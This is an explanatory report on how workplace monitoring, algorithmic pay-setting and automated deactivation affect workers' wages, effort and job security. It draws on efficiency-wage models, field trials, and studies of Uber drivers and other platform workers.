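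### Why employers pay more when they cannot watch

In 1984 the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how high an efficiency wage has to be. In their model, a worker either does the job properly or shirks, and the only penalty for shirking is dismissal. Their condition uses five quantities:

- e is what an hour of proper effort costs the worker, in dollars.
- q is the rate at which the firm catches a shirker. At 0.5 a year, it takes two years on average, and at 5 a year about ten weeks.
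- V is the value of being unemployed, including the chance of finding another job.
- r is the discount rate, which measures how much less the worker values money that comes later.
- b is the rate at which jobs end for ordinary reasons, such as a closure or a family move.

A shirker saves e every hour but risks losing the job at rate q. Shirking therefore pays unless the job is worth at least e/q more than unemployment. To make it worth that much, the employer has to offer

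wage ≥ rV + e + (r + b)e/q

Here rV is the hourly income that would leave the worker as well off as being unemployed, and e compensates for the effort. The last term is a premium that gives the worker something to lose if dismissed. It rises with r and b because workers have less reason to protect a job that may soon end anyway.

Suppose effort (e) costs a warehouse picker $4 an hour, rV is $14, and r + b is 0.5 a year. Then rV + e is $18, the picker's reservation wage in the earlier examples. The table assumes a 2,000-hour year.

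| Rate at which the firm catches shirkers | How much more the job must be worth than unemployment | Premium per hour | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | $16,000 | $4.00 | $22.00 |
| 5 a year | $1,600 | $0.40 | $18.40 |

If software lets the firm catch shirkers ten times as quickly, the wage it needs to pay falls by $3.60, or 16%. The picker has no bargaining power in this model, and the $4 premium existed only because the firm could not see who was working.

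In the model, employment also rises. A warehouse that pays $22 an hour turns down work that would bring in $20 an hour, but at $18.40 it hires someone to do it. If many firms do the same, unemployed people find jobs sooner, so V rises and pulls the wage partway back up. If an extra hour of work were worth $22 however many people firms hired, they would keep hiring until the wage returned to $22, and workers would gain from having more jobs to choose from. If the warehouse has a fixed number of orders, it has no reason to hire more people, and the wage cut stays.

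### Monitoring that adds no output

In the Shapiro-Stiglitz model, the employer always pays just enough to prevent shirking, so nobody shirks at either wage. The picker collects 60 items an hour both before and after the software arrives, but earns $3.60 an hour less afterwards. If the software costs $1 an hour, the firm saves $2.60 and the other dollar pays for the software, which doesn't raise output. The firm would buy it at any price below $3.60 an hour.

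The economist Daron Acemoglu has raised this worry about AI. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as a concern that AI will allow intrusive monitoring that moves income from workers to employers without much gain in productivity. In *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu blames the way firms use and develop AI rather than the technology itself, and doubts that more competition would be enough to fix it. The picker example suggests why, since a warehouse that refused to monitor would pay $2.60 more for each hour of work than its rivals. But Acemoglu also wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms of AI were imminent or substantial.

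*A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) makes a similar argument about older technology. Until the 1980s, a trucking firm had only a vague idea of where its drivers were. Satellite tracking then let it see where each truck was and remove slack from the schedule. Driving took as much skill as before, but drivers had lost some power over their employer. Skott and Guy call this power-biased technological change, in contrast to the more common explanation that computers raised inequality by favouring skilled workers.

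In the model, workers choose how hard to work, not just whether to work or shirk. Firms become better at monitoring only one of two groups of workers. The effect on that group's pay depends on how easily firms can substitute one group's work for the other's. The table compares the simulation results under the weakest and strongest monitoring, converted here into percentage changes.

| Ease of replacing one group's work with the other's | Monitored workers' effort | Their wage | Their wage per unit of effort | Their unemployment | Other group's wage |
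|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | +60% | +29% | −20% | 21% to 18% | +33% |
| Low | +53% | +4% | −32% | 21% to 19% | +51% |
| Very low | +36% | −43% | −58% | 21% to 25% | +82% |

Monitored workers can earn more because hidden effort hurts workers as well as firms. A firm that can't check effort gets too little of it and creates too few jobs. But if the firm needs monitored and other workers in nearly fixed proportions, extra effort from one group soon becomes worth little, as when pickers work faster on a fixed number of orders. In all three cases, the monitored workers get less for each unit of effort and gain less than the other group.

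Skott and Guy think the lower two rows are more realistic, because studies of skilled and unskilled workers find that firms cannot easily replace one with the other. The middle row uses the same production formula as the earlier scarcity example, in which cheap AI planning more than tripled the wage for physical work. Closer monitoring works against that rise because it makes people work harder, which makes physical work less scarce.

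These are simulations with chosen numbers, not estimates from pay data, and an economy with 21% unemployment does not closely resemble the United States or Britain. Skott and Guy say only that their model could explain part of the rise in inequality in those two countries from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. *Power Biased Technical Change*, a later article, makes a similarly cautious claim about how much of that rise is explained by better control of workers.

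The effect of monitoring on pay is also hard to separate from the effect of making skills less scarce. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an AI system that uses a camera on an aircraft mechanic's hard hat to give instructions so clear that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them. They expect mechanics' pay to fall, as inventory clerks' pay did, even if airlines hire more of them. But the camera could also let an airline see who was slacking. If pay fell after the airline introduced such a system, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall came from monitoring and how much from the work requiring less skill. The effect of monitoring is easier to isolate for truck drivers, because tracking them doesn't reduce the skill their work requires.

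### Why hourly pay may not fall

Close monitoring can go together with high wages. In an interview reported in Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI’s Risks* (2021), Acemoglu criticised the use of AI to monitor workers but noted that Amazon "pays a much higher wage". One explanation is that a firm that can see effort also demands more of it. Suppose the warehouse installs the software and sets a pace that doubles the cost of effort, from $4 to $8 an hour. The wage it has to pay becomes

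$14 + $8 + (0.5 × $8 ÷ 5) = $22.80

The picker now earns 80 cents more than before the software, but after subtracting the cost of effort, the job is worth $14.80 an hour instead of $18. A survey that recorded only wages would show an improvement.

Some American workers report pressure of this kind. In a survey of 1,273 workers by Hertel-Fernandez (2024), *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, 37% said their employer tracked their productivity electronically at least some of the time. Those who reported more intensive tracking were more likely to feel they had to work faster than was healthy or safe, and they had more injuries. These differences remained after adjusting for the kind of worker and workplace, but employers may also track workers more in jobs that are already dangerous and fast-paced. Workers at all levels of earnings reported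 similar amounts of surveillance.

Better measurement also makes it easier for a firm to pay people for what they produce and rely less on the threat of dismissal. The risk is that people paid by the piece will rush. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (2013) describes a field experiment at a data-entry business that moved workers from hourly pay to piece rates. The workers entered more data, and with enough monitoring the firm could also improve the quality of the data.

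A picker who collects 60 items an hour for $22 earns about 37 cents an item. At the same rate, someone who picks 80 would earn $29.33 an hour. Fast pickers would therefore gain from a switch to piece rates, unless the firm cut the rate once it saw how quickly people could work, or used the monitoring data to set a different rate for each picker.

Workers may also want compensation for being watched. *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* reports that gig workers tend to demand higher wages for monitored jobs, partly because they worry about privacy. If the picker wants an extra $1 an hour to work with the software, the wage falls by $2.60 instead of $3.60. If the software costs $1 an hour, the firm stops gaining once the picker wants an extra $2.60 an hour, unless output also rises.

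Monitoring can also make people less willing to work hard. In Belloc and colleagues' model, surveillance makes the threat of dismissal more credible, but it also damages trust, which makes the same work feel harder. Surveillance may also help managers organise the work better. Which effect is largest depends on the workplace, and perhaps on whether workers have a say through a works council.

### Studies that measured effort but not pay

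Truck drivers are Skott and Guy's main example, but the trucking research is mostly about productivity. *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021) summarises earlier work by Baker and Hubbard, which found that on-board computers in American trucks raised productivity and helped firms grow. It also cites a study by de Rochambeau in which Liberian truck drivers put in more effort under monitoring. As described there, neither result shows what happened to drivers' wages, so this evidence does not test the claim that tracking reduced truckers' power over their pay.

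More monitoring does not always produce more effort. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) reports a randomised trial with people hired through an online labour market, all of whom had been working under surveillance software. Some had to keep using it and others could stop. On average, letting people stop made no significant difference to their performance.

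Whether managers gave a reason did matter. Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* describes the trial of 434 workers on the freelance site Upwork. Low performers who had to keep the monitoring software without an explanation produced about 17% less than those who could turn it off. High performers who could turn it off, also without an explanation, produced about 17% less than those who were still monitored. These workers did not see the end of monitoring as a reward and said they would rather have more money.

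The trial is a good test of whether such software raises output, but a poor test of the efficiency-wage theory because Kala and Lyons did not test whether an employer could hire the same people for less once it could monitor them. So a firm might see no gain in output, as in this trial, and still save money by paying its next hires less.

### Studies that observed pay

A study of Freelancer, another site for hiring people online, comes closer to testing that. *Moral Hazards and Effects of IT-enabled Monitoring Systems in Online Labor Markets* compares projects before and after the site introduced monitoring software in 2015, using a control group to allow for other changes. Employers became less willing to pay extra for workers with strong reputations. More people bid for the work, and employers got better value from projects paid by the hour.

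Employers pay a reputation premium partly for trust. An employer who cannot see whether a web designer is working may pay more for one with 200 good reviews. Software that records the screen makes those reviews less valuable, as the theory predicts for established workers. Newcomers may have gained, because they could now compete without reviews. However, the premium isn't quite an efficiency wage, since employers also pay it for skill, and freelancers can switch employers within days.

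The most detailed evidence on how the gains from monitoring are divided comes from minibuses in Nairobi. Drivers there pay the owner a fixed sum each day and keep any fares above it. The owner pays for repairs, so drivers have good reason to speed and to drive off the road to get around traffic. *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) reports a trial in which researchers put tracking devices in minibuses and randomly chose which owners could see the data. The trial covered 255 vehicles and lasted six months, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024).

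Owners who could see the data lowered the daily sum by about 5%, which gave drivers less reason to take risks. Repair costs fell by about 45%, and by the fourth month profits were almost 14% higher. Drivers collected about as much revenue as before but worked about 10% more hours, in a trade where 14-hour days are common. One of the researchers, David Schönholzer, said the drivers got no financial benefit. If their daily income stayed the same, their hourly pay fell by about 9%.

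In the 2021 version, Kelley and colleagues also estimated that monitoring reduced the arrangement's value to the driver by $31, from $442, and raised its value to the owner by $41. The driver's loss offset about three-quarters of the owner's gain, leaving a net gain of only $10. Most of the driver's loss came from longer hours and more careful driving, which they estimated to be 20% more burdensome than the old way of working.

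Yet 98% of the drivers said they preferred to work with the device. Owners had often suspected them of reckless driving, and the data let careful drivers prove otherwise. The model behind the $31 estimate includes money, effort and risk, but not the value of being trusted. The drivers' answers suggest this value was large, although some may have been reluctant to criticise a device their employer liked. Pickers might feel differently about a headset, because a warehouse supervisor can already see roughly what they are doing and they have less need for data to prove it.

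### The trial at a Chinese car maker

In *Money or Monitoring*, Cai, Luo and Wang (2025) tested closer monitoring and higher pay at the same electric-car factory. The monitors were people, not software. Staff already visited each workstation about 11 times a week, for around five minutes at a time. For six weeks, the company had a monitor make one extra visit a week to randomly chosen stations, spending about eight minutes there and rating every worker on a form. These stations had 116 workers, and the comparison stations had 200.

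The extra visits raised team managers' monthly scores by 3.1 points from an average of about 81, mostly because quality and safety improved. Workers received 23 yuan (a few dollars) more a month in performance bonuses, but their hours and monthly earnings did not change significantly. The share of workers still at the company at the end of the year fell by 12.5 percentage points, and those who quit were no worse at the job than those who stayed.

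Hiring, training and equipping a new worker costs the company 2,193 yuan, so the extra departures cost 274 yuan per monitored worker. Better work brought in about 116 yuan per worker over the six weeks. Cai and colleagues put the net loss at 158 yuan per worker. That figure seems to leave out the monitors' time, which adds about 17 yuan per worker to the loss.

The loss depends on how long the benefits last. If the improvement continued at the same rate and nobody else quit, the company would recover its costs after about four months. Managers' scores kept improving during the study, but the gain in bonuses peaked in the first two months and then shrank, so the company could not count on recovering its costs that quickly.

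In a separate part of the study, the company offered some new recruits a signing bonus of 1,600 yuan, nearly half a month's pay, and gave others the same amount as a surprise after a month. Both groups worked more hours and were less likely to quit, but their work did not get better. Both bonuses brought in more than they cost. This partly supports the efficiency-wage theory, since people who valued the job more held on to it. However, workers had to repay the bonus if they left before the end of December, and the researchers measured departures at the end of the year, so some may have stayed only to keep the money.

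The trial recorded pay but could not show whether monitoring lowers wages in the long run. The company paid new workers a standard hourly rate and did not change it for those monitored more closely. An employer that needed to pay a smaller premium would probably reduce it slowly, through lower starting pay and smaller raises, and the six-week trial was too short to show that.

Even if the monitoring visits had been free, the extra departures would have cost the company more than twice what the better work brought in, so using software to make monitoring cheaper would not have solved its problem. Workers might mind software less than visits from a person, or they might mind it more because it is constant. About a quarter of new recruits at this factory normally quit within ten days, so people could evidently find something else to do. In a town with one large warehouse, fewer workers would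 leave, and the same monitoring could pay off for the firm.

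## What happens when software sets each worker's pay

The records firms use to monitor workers can also help software estimate the lowest pay each would accept. An employer with monopsony power already pays less than the marginal product of labour because its workers cannot easily leave. If software sets pay separately for each worker, the employer can hire more people and still keep more of what they produce. Studies of Uber and other platforms give good evidence that these companies have power over pay. There is much less evidence that they use it to tailor offers to individual workers, and almost none that ordinary employers do.

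### How monopsony power lowers pay

A firm that pays everyone the same wage has to raise pay for its whole workforce to attract one more person. Its most profitable wage is

wage = marginal product × ε ÷ (1 + ε)

Epsilon (ε) measures how readily workers leave when pay falls. If ε is 4, a 1% pay cut reduces the firm's labour by 4%, because people quit or work fewer hours. For a warehouse picker whose work is worth $30 an hour, the formula gives an hourly wage of $24 when ε is 4 and $15 when ε is 1. If a small cut would drive almost everyone away, ε is very large and the wage is close to $30.

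Suppose the warehouse has 100 pickers earning $24 an hour and ε is 4. A 1% raise would cost 24 cents an hour for each picker, or $24 in total. It would attract four more pickers, each bringing in $6 an hour more than they cost, so the firm would gain $24 and be no better off. If ε is 1, a 1% raise attracts only one more picker, and the gain and the cost balance at a wage of $15.

Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of research on employers' power over pay, trace that power to three sources. Workers may struggle to find other jobs, prefer one employer for reasons other than pay, or have few employers to choose from. AI direction could raise or lower ε. A picker who can work in any warehouse with a headset has more choice than one who knows only one building. But a driver with thousands of good ratings on one app may have to start with none on another.

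### How readily platform workers leave

Researchers have found that ε is low on platforms, even though workers can switch between apps in seconds, which ought to make it high. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) studied Mechanical Turk, Amazon's former task marketplace. It compared rewards across a large set of tasks and reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods put ε at about 0.1, so an employer who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the labour. At that ε, the formula gives a wage of $2.73 for work worth $30.

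In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen used experiments that randomly varied Uber drivers' pay to compare drivers who could also work for one competing platform with drivers who could not. Access to the competitor nearly doubled ε. According to the formula, a profit-maximizing employer would set pay 68% below the marginal product without the competitor and about 50% below it with the competitor. For work worth $30 an hour, pay would be $9.60 without the competitor and about $15 with it.

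The formula implies these percentages, but Caldwell and Oehlsen did not observe Uber taking that much. Pay experiments can also miss drivers who would leave only after months of low pay, and the risk of losing them gives Uber a reason to pay more than the formula suggests. Uber supplied the data and Oehlsen used to work there, although the results do not make the company look good.

*Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy* (Fisher, 2025) models both drivers and passengers and finds a much smaller effect. In the model, a platform with power over drivers charges a higher commission, which lowers their pay without making rides cheaper. Using public data on Uber, Fisher estimates that this power reduces drivers' earnings by 15%. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but a second app evidently gives drivers some protection.

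### A separate offer for each worker

The formula assumes that everyone gets the same wage, but personalised pay lets an employer pay each worker differently. Suppose the lowest wages four people would accept for a job are $12, $15, $18 and $21 an hour, and each would produce $25 an hour. The last column below shows how much more the workers earn in total than the least they would have accepted.

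| What the firm offers | People hired | Average pay | Firm's profit per hour | Workers' surplus per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 to everyone | 1 | $12.00 | $13 | $0 |
| $15 to everyone | 2 | $15.00 | $20 | $3 |
| $18 to everyone | 3 | $18.00 | $21 | $9 |
| $21 to everyone | 4 | $21.00 | $16 | $18 |
| Each person's own minimum | 4 | $16.50 | $34 | $0 |

With a single wage, the firm does best by paying $18 an hour and hiring three people. It turns away the fourth, whose work is worth $4 an hour more than they ask, because raising everyone's wage to $21 would mean paying the other three a total of $9 an hour more.

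With personalised offers, the firm hires all four. Employment rises by a third, average pay falls by $1.50, and profit rises by $13 an hour. Of that increase, $4 is what the fourth person produces beyond their $21 wage, and $9 comes from paying two people $12 and $15 instead of $18. The fourth person has a job but is no better off, because $21 is the least they would accept.

This differs from a bonus for good work because all four people here produce the same amount, and the lowest offer goes to whoever has the worst alternatives.

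The firm needs a good estimate of each person's reservation wage. If it offers the first person $11 and they refuse, its profit falls from $34 to $21, which is no better than paying everyone $18. A cautious firm would add a margin to each offer. With a margin of $1, it earns $30 and the workers keep $4 in total. With a margin above $3.25, it earns less than it would with the single wage.

Platforms can easily learn the lowest pay each driver will accept because they make drivers many offers a day and record the responses. A warehouse that reviews pay once a year learns far less about its pickers. In *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*, Chen, Ding and colleagues found from an experiment at Uber that responses to pay vary between drivers and for the same driver over time, and that starting a shift is costly for drivers. Someone already on the road may therefore accept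 a fare that would not have persuaded them to start work.

Personalised pay also depends on weak competition. If another firm offers everyone $18, the people who would have accepted $12 and $15 can go there, so the first firm has to match it. If both firms know that each person produces $25, they have reason to bid pay up towards that amount. A legal minimum wage can also rule out the lowest offers.

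Workers find it harder to push for better offers if they cannot compare them. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) points out that each ride-hailing driver sees only their own transactions, while the platform has data on everyone's. An AI agent could also tailor its offers to each worker. But RentAHuman has a large surplus of applicants, so an agent there could probably find someone willing to work for low pay without knowing anything about them.

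### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pay

Until 2023, British passengers paid Uber according to the distance and duration of a trip, and Uber kept a fixed share, most recently 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London that February and across the country by the summer. Its software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

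Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used data protection law to get their records from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers. Worker Info Exchange also commissioned the study, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. The pay figures below are adjusted for inflation but are before fuel, insurance and other expenses.

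| Average pay | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour available on the app, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Per hour driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall in hourly pay came from extra waiting. The two measures imply that drivers spent about 60% of their working time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had taken on too many new people. Since Uber does not pay for waiting time, extra drivers cost it little. Waiting could also have increased under the old fixed rates, so the 14% fall is weak evidence about the effect of personalised pay.

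The study has clearer evidence on how Uber and its drivers divide the fare. Uber's average share stayed at 25%, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. Uber took more than half of some fares and paid drivers more than the whole fare on others. It kept a larger percentage of expensive fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips. Under the old system, a higher fare always meant more money for the driver.

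Binns and colleagues also calculate that the money left for Uber after paying drivers rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. This comparison is less reliable because the earlier period began in January 2020, when Uber's commission was still 20%, and included the worst of the pandemic. Inflation may also account for part of the rise, and the records lack passengers' fares for the year just before dynamic pricing.

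Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues say this drop is bigger than the one for all drivers, which makes sense only if these figures are not adjusted for inflation.

The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and drivers unhappy with Uber may have been more likely to volunteer. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers.

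Uber said it did not recognise the figures. It said British drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or they work longer. Uber also told the BBC that its average share had been stable for several years, and Binns and colleagues' average of 25% supports that.

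There is some evidence of a larger change in the United States. The Guardian's *Second study finds Uber used opaque algorithm to dramatically boost profits* (2025) reports research by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School on 24,532 trips by one American driver. Uber's share of that driver's fares rose from about 32% when the company introduced a similar system in 2022 to more than 42% by the end of 2024. One driver cannot represent the whole country. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) claims more generally that platforms are taking a growing share of revenue, which fits Sherman's figures but not the British average.

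### Whether the offers are personal

Dynamic pay depends on the trip, while personalised pay depends on the worker, and a company could use either alone. The British study mainly concerns dynamic pay.

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argued in 2023 that ride-hailing companies personalise pay, a practice she calls algorithmic wage discrimination. Popular Information's *How companies are using AI to pay workers as little as possible* summarises her findings. Companies collect data on where drivers live, when they usually work and how much they aim to earn. Their software may then offer less to drivers who tend to accept offers, or who will keep driving until they reach a daily target. One driver suspected that the app had held back rides when he was one trip short of a $100 bonus. Uber disputed her findings.

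Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón describe another case in *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. A Lyft driver named Nicole worked on Saturdays until she had made the $200 she needed for a loan payment. Within two months her daily earnings had dropped by as much as $50, and over the following year they dropped by another $50. A driver could see the same drop whether Lyft had personalised her pay or many new drivers had started working in her city.

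Pay differences between drivers do not settle the question either. Dubal and Negrón cite research co-written by Uber's chief economist in which women driving for Uber earned about 7% less than men, even though the pay formula did not use gender.

A test by Binns and colleagues gives some evidence on whether Uber pays drivers differently for the same trip, although they designed it to measure how predictable pay was. They trained a statistical model to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as its length and the time of day. A model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely on trips from 2023, so drivers' experience of which jobs paid well had become much less useful. But a model trained on trips from 2023 explained 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. If Uber were paying some drivers half as much as others for the same trip, the model should have done worse. The test could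 still miss smaller differences, such as paying eager drivers 5% less, because most of the variation in pay probably comes from differences in trip length.

Uber's statements differ on whether it tailors offers to individual drivers. In early 2024 its chief executive told investors that the company was working on targeting trips according to drivers' preferences and behaviour, to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". In 2025 the company told the Guardian that its upfront prices were not personalised and that its pricing algorithms did not use drivers' personal characteristics.

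Both statements could be true if the software chooses which driver sees a trip without changing the price. If it sends the worst-paid trips to the drivers most likely to accept them, those drivers earn less, much as they would if the software set pay for each driver individually. To tell whether this happens, an outside researcher would need to know which trips Uber offered to each driver, including the ones the driver refused.

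### The platforms' case

Platforms argue that their pricing helps both passengers and drivers. Hall, an economist at the University of Alabama, concludes in the review *Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation* that ride-hailing is cheaper, quicker to arrive and more reliable than taxis. Drivers choose their own hours, and Uber shows them the pay, distance and expected duration of a trip before they accept it.

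There is also a good reason for pay to vary. Chen and colleagues found that passenger demand is high at times when drivers need higher pay to be willing to work. A flat rate per mile would attract too few drivers then, and passengers would have to wait. Varying Uber's share also makes some extra trips possible. On the trips where the driver's pay exceeded the fare, a fixed 25% commission would have required a higher fare or lower pay, and some of those trips might not have happened.

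This argument supports pay that varies by time and place, but it is a weaker justification for paying two drivers differently for the same trip. The best argument for doing that is that it can let a firm hire more people. In the example above, the fourth worker gets a job only because the firm can pay that worker $21 without raising everyone else's wage.

Passengers wait less when more drivers are sitting idle nearby, so drivers also bear some of the cost of quick service. In most months since the start of 2023, the drivers in the British study spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Under personalised pay, workers may also earn less in exchange for flexibility. A parent who can work only during school hours may accept less from an app that allows it. With a single rate, the parent gets the flexibility and the ordinary wage. Software that can detect the parent's lower reservation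 wage could reduce the pay until the parent no longer benefits from the flexibility.

### Low pay and pay software in other jobs

Delivery workers face similar uncertainty. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) draws on interviews with 95 American platform workers and a survey of 127 in Texas. Six of the seven companies it covers used algorithms that left workers unable to tell how their pay was calculated. The median worker in the survey made $5.12 an hour after subtracting expenses and the value of benefits that an employee would receive. One driver in Houston said he made $20 in some hours and $2 in others. The survey did not use a random sample, so it cannot show what is typical even in Texas. It also cannot show whether the companies personalised anyone's pay.

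To see whether such systems are spreading to ordinary employers, Dubal and Negrón reviewed 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers. They judged 20 highly likely to enable what they call surveillance pay. Five of the 20 make products for customer service, four for health care, one for delivery and one for manufacturing, and the other nine sell to many industries. Sixteen link their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most don't show workers the data or reasoning behind their pay.

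Dubal and Negrón reviewed what the products can do and did not observe what any employer paid. Their definition is also broader than personalised pay in the worked example, because it includes software that sets pay bands for a whole workforce and software that adjusts bonuses for performance. A call-centre agent whose bonus depends on an AI system's score may find the bonus unfair or hard to predict, but the employer can calculate it without estimating how little the agent would accept. The 20 companies are therefore evidence that employers can buy the necessary tools, but weak evidence that employers use them to make the lowest offer a worker would accept.

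The World Bank argues that AI makes it easier for employers to use the power they already have over pay. A human manager cannot negotiate separately with thousands of workers, but software can adjust prices across a city in seconds. The bank also thinks that algorithms can be fairer than human managers, because consistent rules are easier to check. However, it worries that workers often cannot see the rules, challenge a decision or find another employer.

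Its main example outside ride-hailing is data labelling, marking up text and images to train AI. A few large companies buy most of this work from a huge global pool of workers. A 2023 investigation found that some labellers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage there was about $1.20. The World Bank blames the low pay on both the small number of buyers and the large number of workers. Low wages alone are not enough to determine how much each factor contributes, since a surplus of workers can keep pay down even when many firms are hiring.

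### When an AI manager cuts pay

Employers may find it easier to pay less if workers do not resent a low rating from a machine. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested this with 382 players of the video game Minecraft. Each worker had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker received a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Some workers had a human manager, and others had an AI program that rated them by how fast they progressed through the steps of the task.

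Human managers awarded an average bonus of 29 cents, and the AI program awarded 18 cents, about 40% less. Workers considered the program about as fair as the human managers and did not report significantly less motivation. A second program, which had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos, cut bonuses by about 60%. Its workers thought it less fair and felt less motivated.

The first program's large percentage cut amounted to only about 33 cents. Everyone also received $7.80 for taking part, so a worker's total pay fell by 4%, from about $8.67 to $8.34. The paper reports how motivated workers said they were, not how many pickaxes they finished, so it does not show that output did not fall. The result on motivation is also uncertain, because the margin of error for the first program includes a drop in motivation as large as the one under the second.

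The first program also seldom rated workers lower than they had rated themselves, and it was not clearly more likely to do so than a human manager. It rated 88% of attempts as intermediate, and 61% of workers had described themselves that way beforehand. It saved money mostly by almost never rating anyone as advanced, a rating that human managers gave 46% of the time. Workers may have been content with a rating they expected, without knowing that a human would often have rated them higher.

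Dong and colleagues think people react less strongly to an AI system because they do not take its ratings as a personal slight. In support of this, a rating below the worker's own estimate had a smaller effect on how fair the evaluation seemed when it came from the first program than when it came from a human. When human managers gave the ratings after seeing that program's advice, workers reacted much as they did to other human managers. The explanation also fits the Alibaba warehouse experiment, where pickers thought it fairer for an algorithm to assign their work.

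The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and the workers, whose average age was 26, could not talk to one another. By contrast, a warehouse picker who lost 40% of a weekly wage would have rent to pay, could compare payslips with colleagues and might be able to move to another warehouse.

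## Job security under AI direction

A picker's earnings depend on how long the job lasts as well as on the hourly wage. Software can end a job by rejecting a worker's score or documents. It can also make workers so easy to schedule and replace that firms stop offering steady work. Recordings of the work can help engineers build a machine to do it. The clearest harm so far is to ride-hailing drivers who lose their accounts by mistake. Robots and robotaxis have changed many jobs, but large numbers of people still work beside them even where they are most common.

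### Removal by software

Platforms such as Uber can block a worker's account, which drivers call deactivation. For someone who drives for a living, this amounts to being fired. The process usually starts when a driver's record fails one of the platform's rules, for example because an insurance card looks forged, a passenger has complained, or the driver's average rating has fallen too low. The platform then suspends the account, with or without a human review, and the driver can appeal.

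Even an accurate check can remove more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 drivers submit a forged document. A program that catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine documents would flag 950 forgers and 1,980 honest drivers. A careful reviewer could clear most of the honest drivers, but a hurried one might remove everyone the program flagged.

Knowles and Green (2026), in *Uber deactivation blunder*, describe a Chicago driver who lost three months' work because Uber mistook her temporary licence for a fake. She says support staff told her that an AI system had flagged it. Uber rejected her appeal but restored her account and paid her estimated lost earnings after a television station asked about the case. The company said a person had made the mistake and that people carry out all its fraud reviews, some with help from AI. According to city records, the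 share of deactivations for alleged fraud rose from just under 20% in 2024 to over 41% in early 2026. The records don't include how many of the accusations were correct.

Permanent removal is fairly rare in any one year. Uber says fewer than 2% of its New York drivers permanently lost their accounts in the first half of 2025 (Khafagy, 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*). At 2% every six months, a driver would have about an 18% chance of removal within five years. A careful driver's risk may be much lower, since Uber attributes most of these removals to fraud and safety incidents. Temporary suspensions are more common. Bienasz reports a 2023 survey in which 67% of California drivers had lost access at some point, although a drivers' group helped run it and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

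Estimates of how often appeals succeed range from under 10% to 90%, largely because they cover different drivers. A civil rights organisation analysed nearly 350 survey responses from deactivated drivers in New York. At least 70% got no warning, and although nearly all had appealed, more than 90% were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, says it won back the accounts of more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that Uber could not confirm the guild's figure and said it might include old cases. A survey of deactivated drivers can easily miss people who are already back at work, while the guild counts only drivers who came to it for help.

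The best records come from Seattle, where a city ordinance let rideshare drivers challenge deactivations with a union's help. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington study, examined about 1,400 cases from July 2021 to January 2023. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back. More than half of the cases concerned minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy of a document instead of the original. Drivers of colour won reinstatement more often than white drivers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the apps more often deactivated drivers of colour for problems they could fix.

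Lyft objected that the study left out drivers who appealed directly to the companies. The 80% is therefore not the success rate for all appeals, or the share of removals that were mistakes.

Winning also took a median of 111 days, which would cost someone earning $800 a week about $12,700 in lost earnings. Driving for another app can make up part of the loss. One man lost his Uber account after drunk passengers attacked him, and he spent almost a year driving only for Lyft, where he found much less work.

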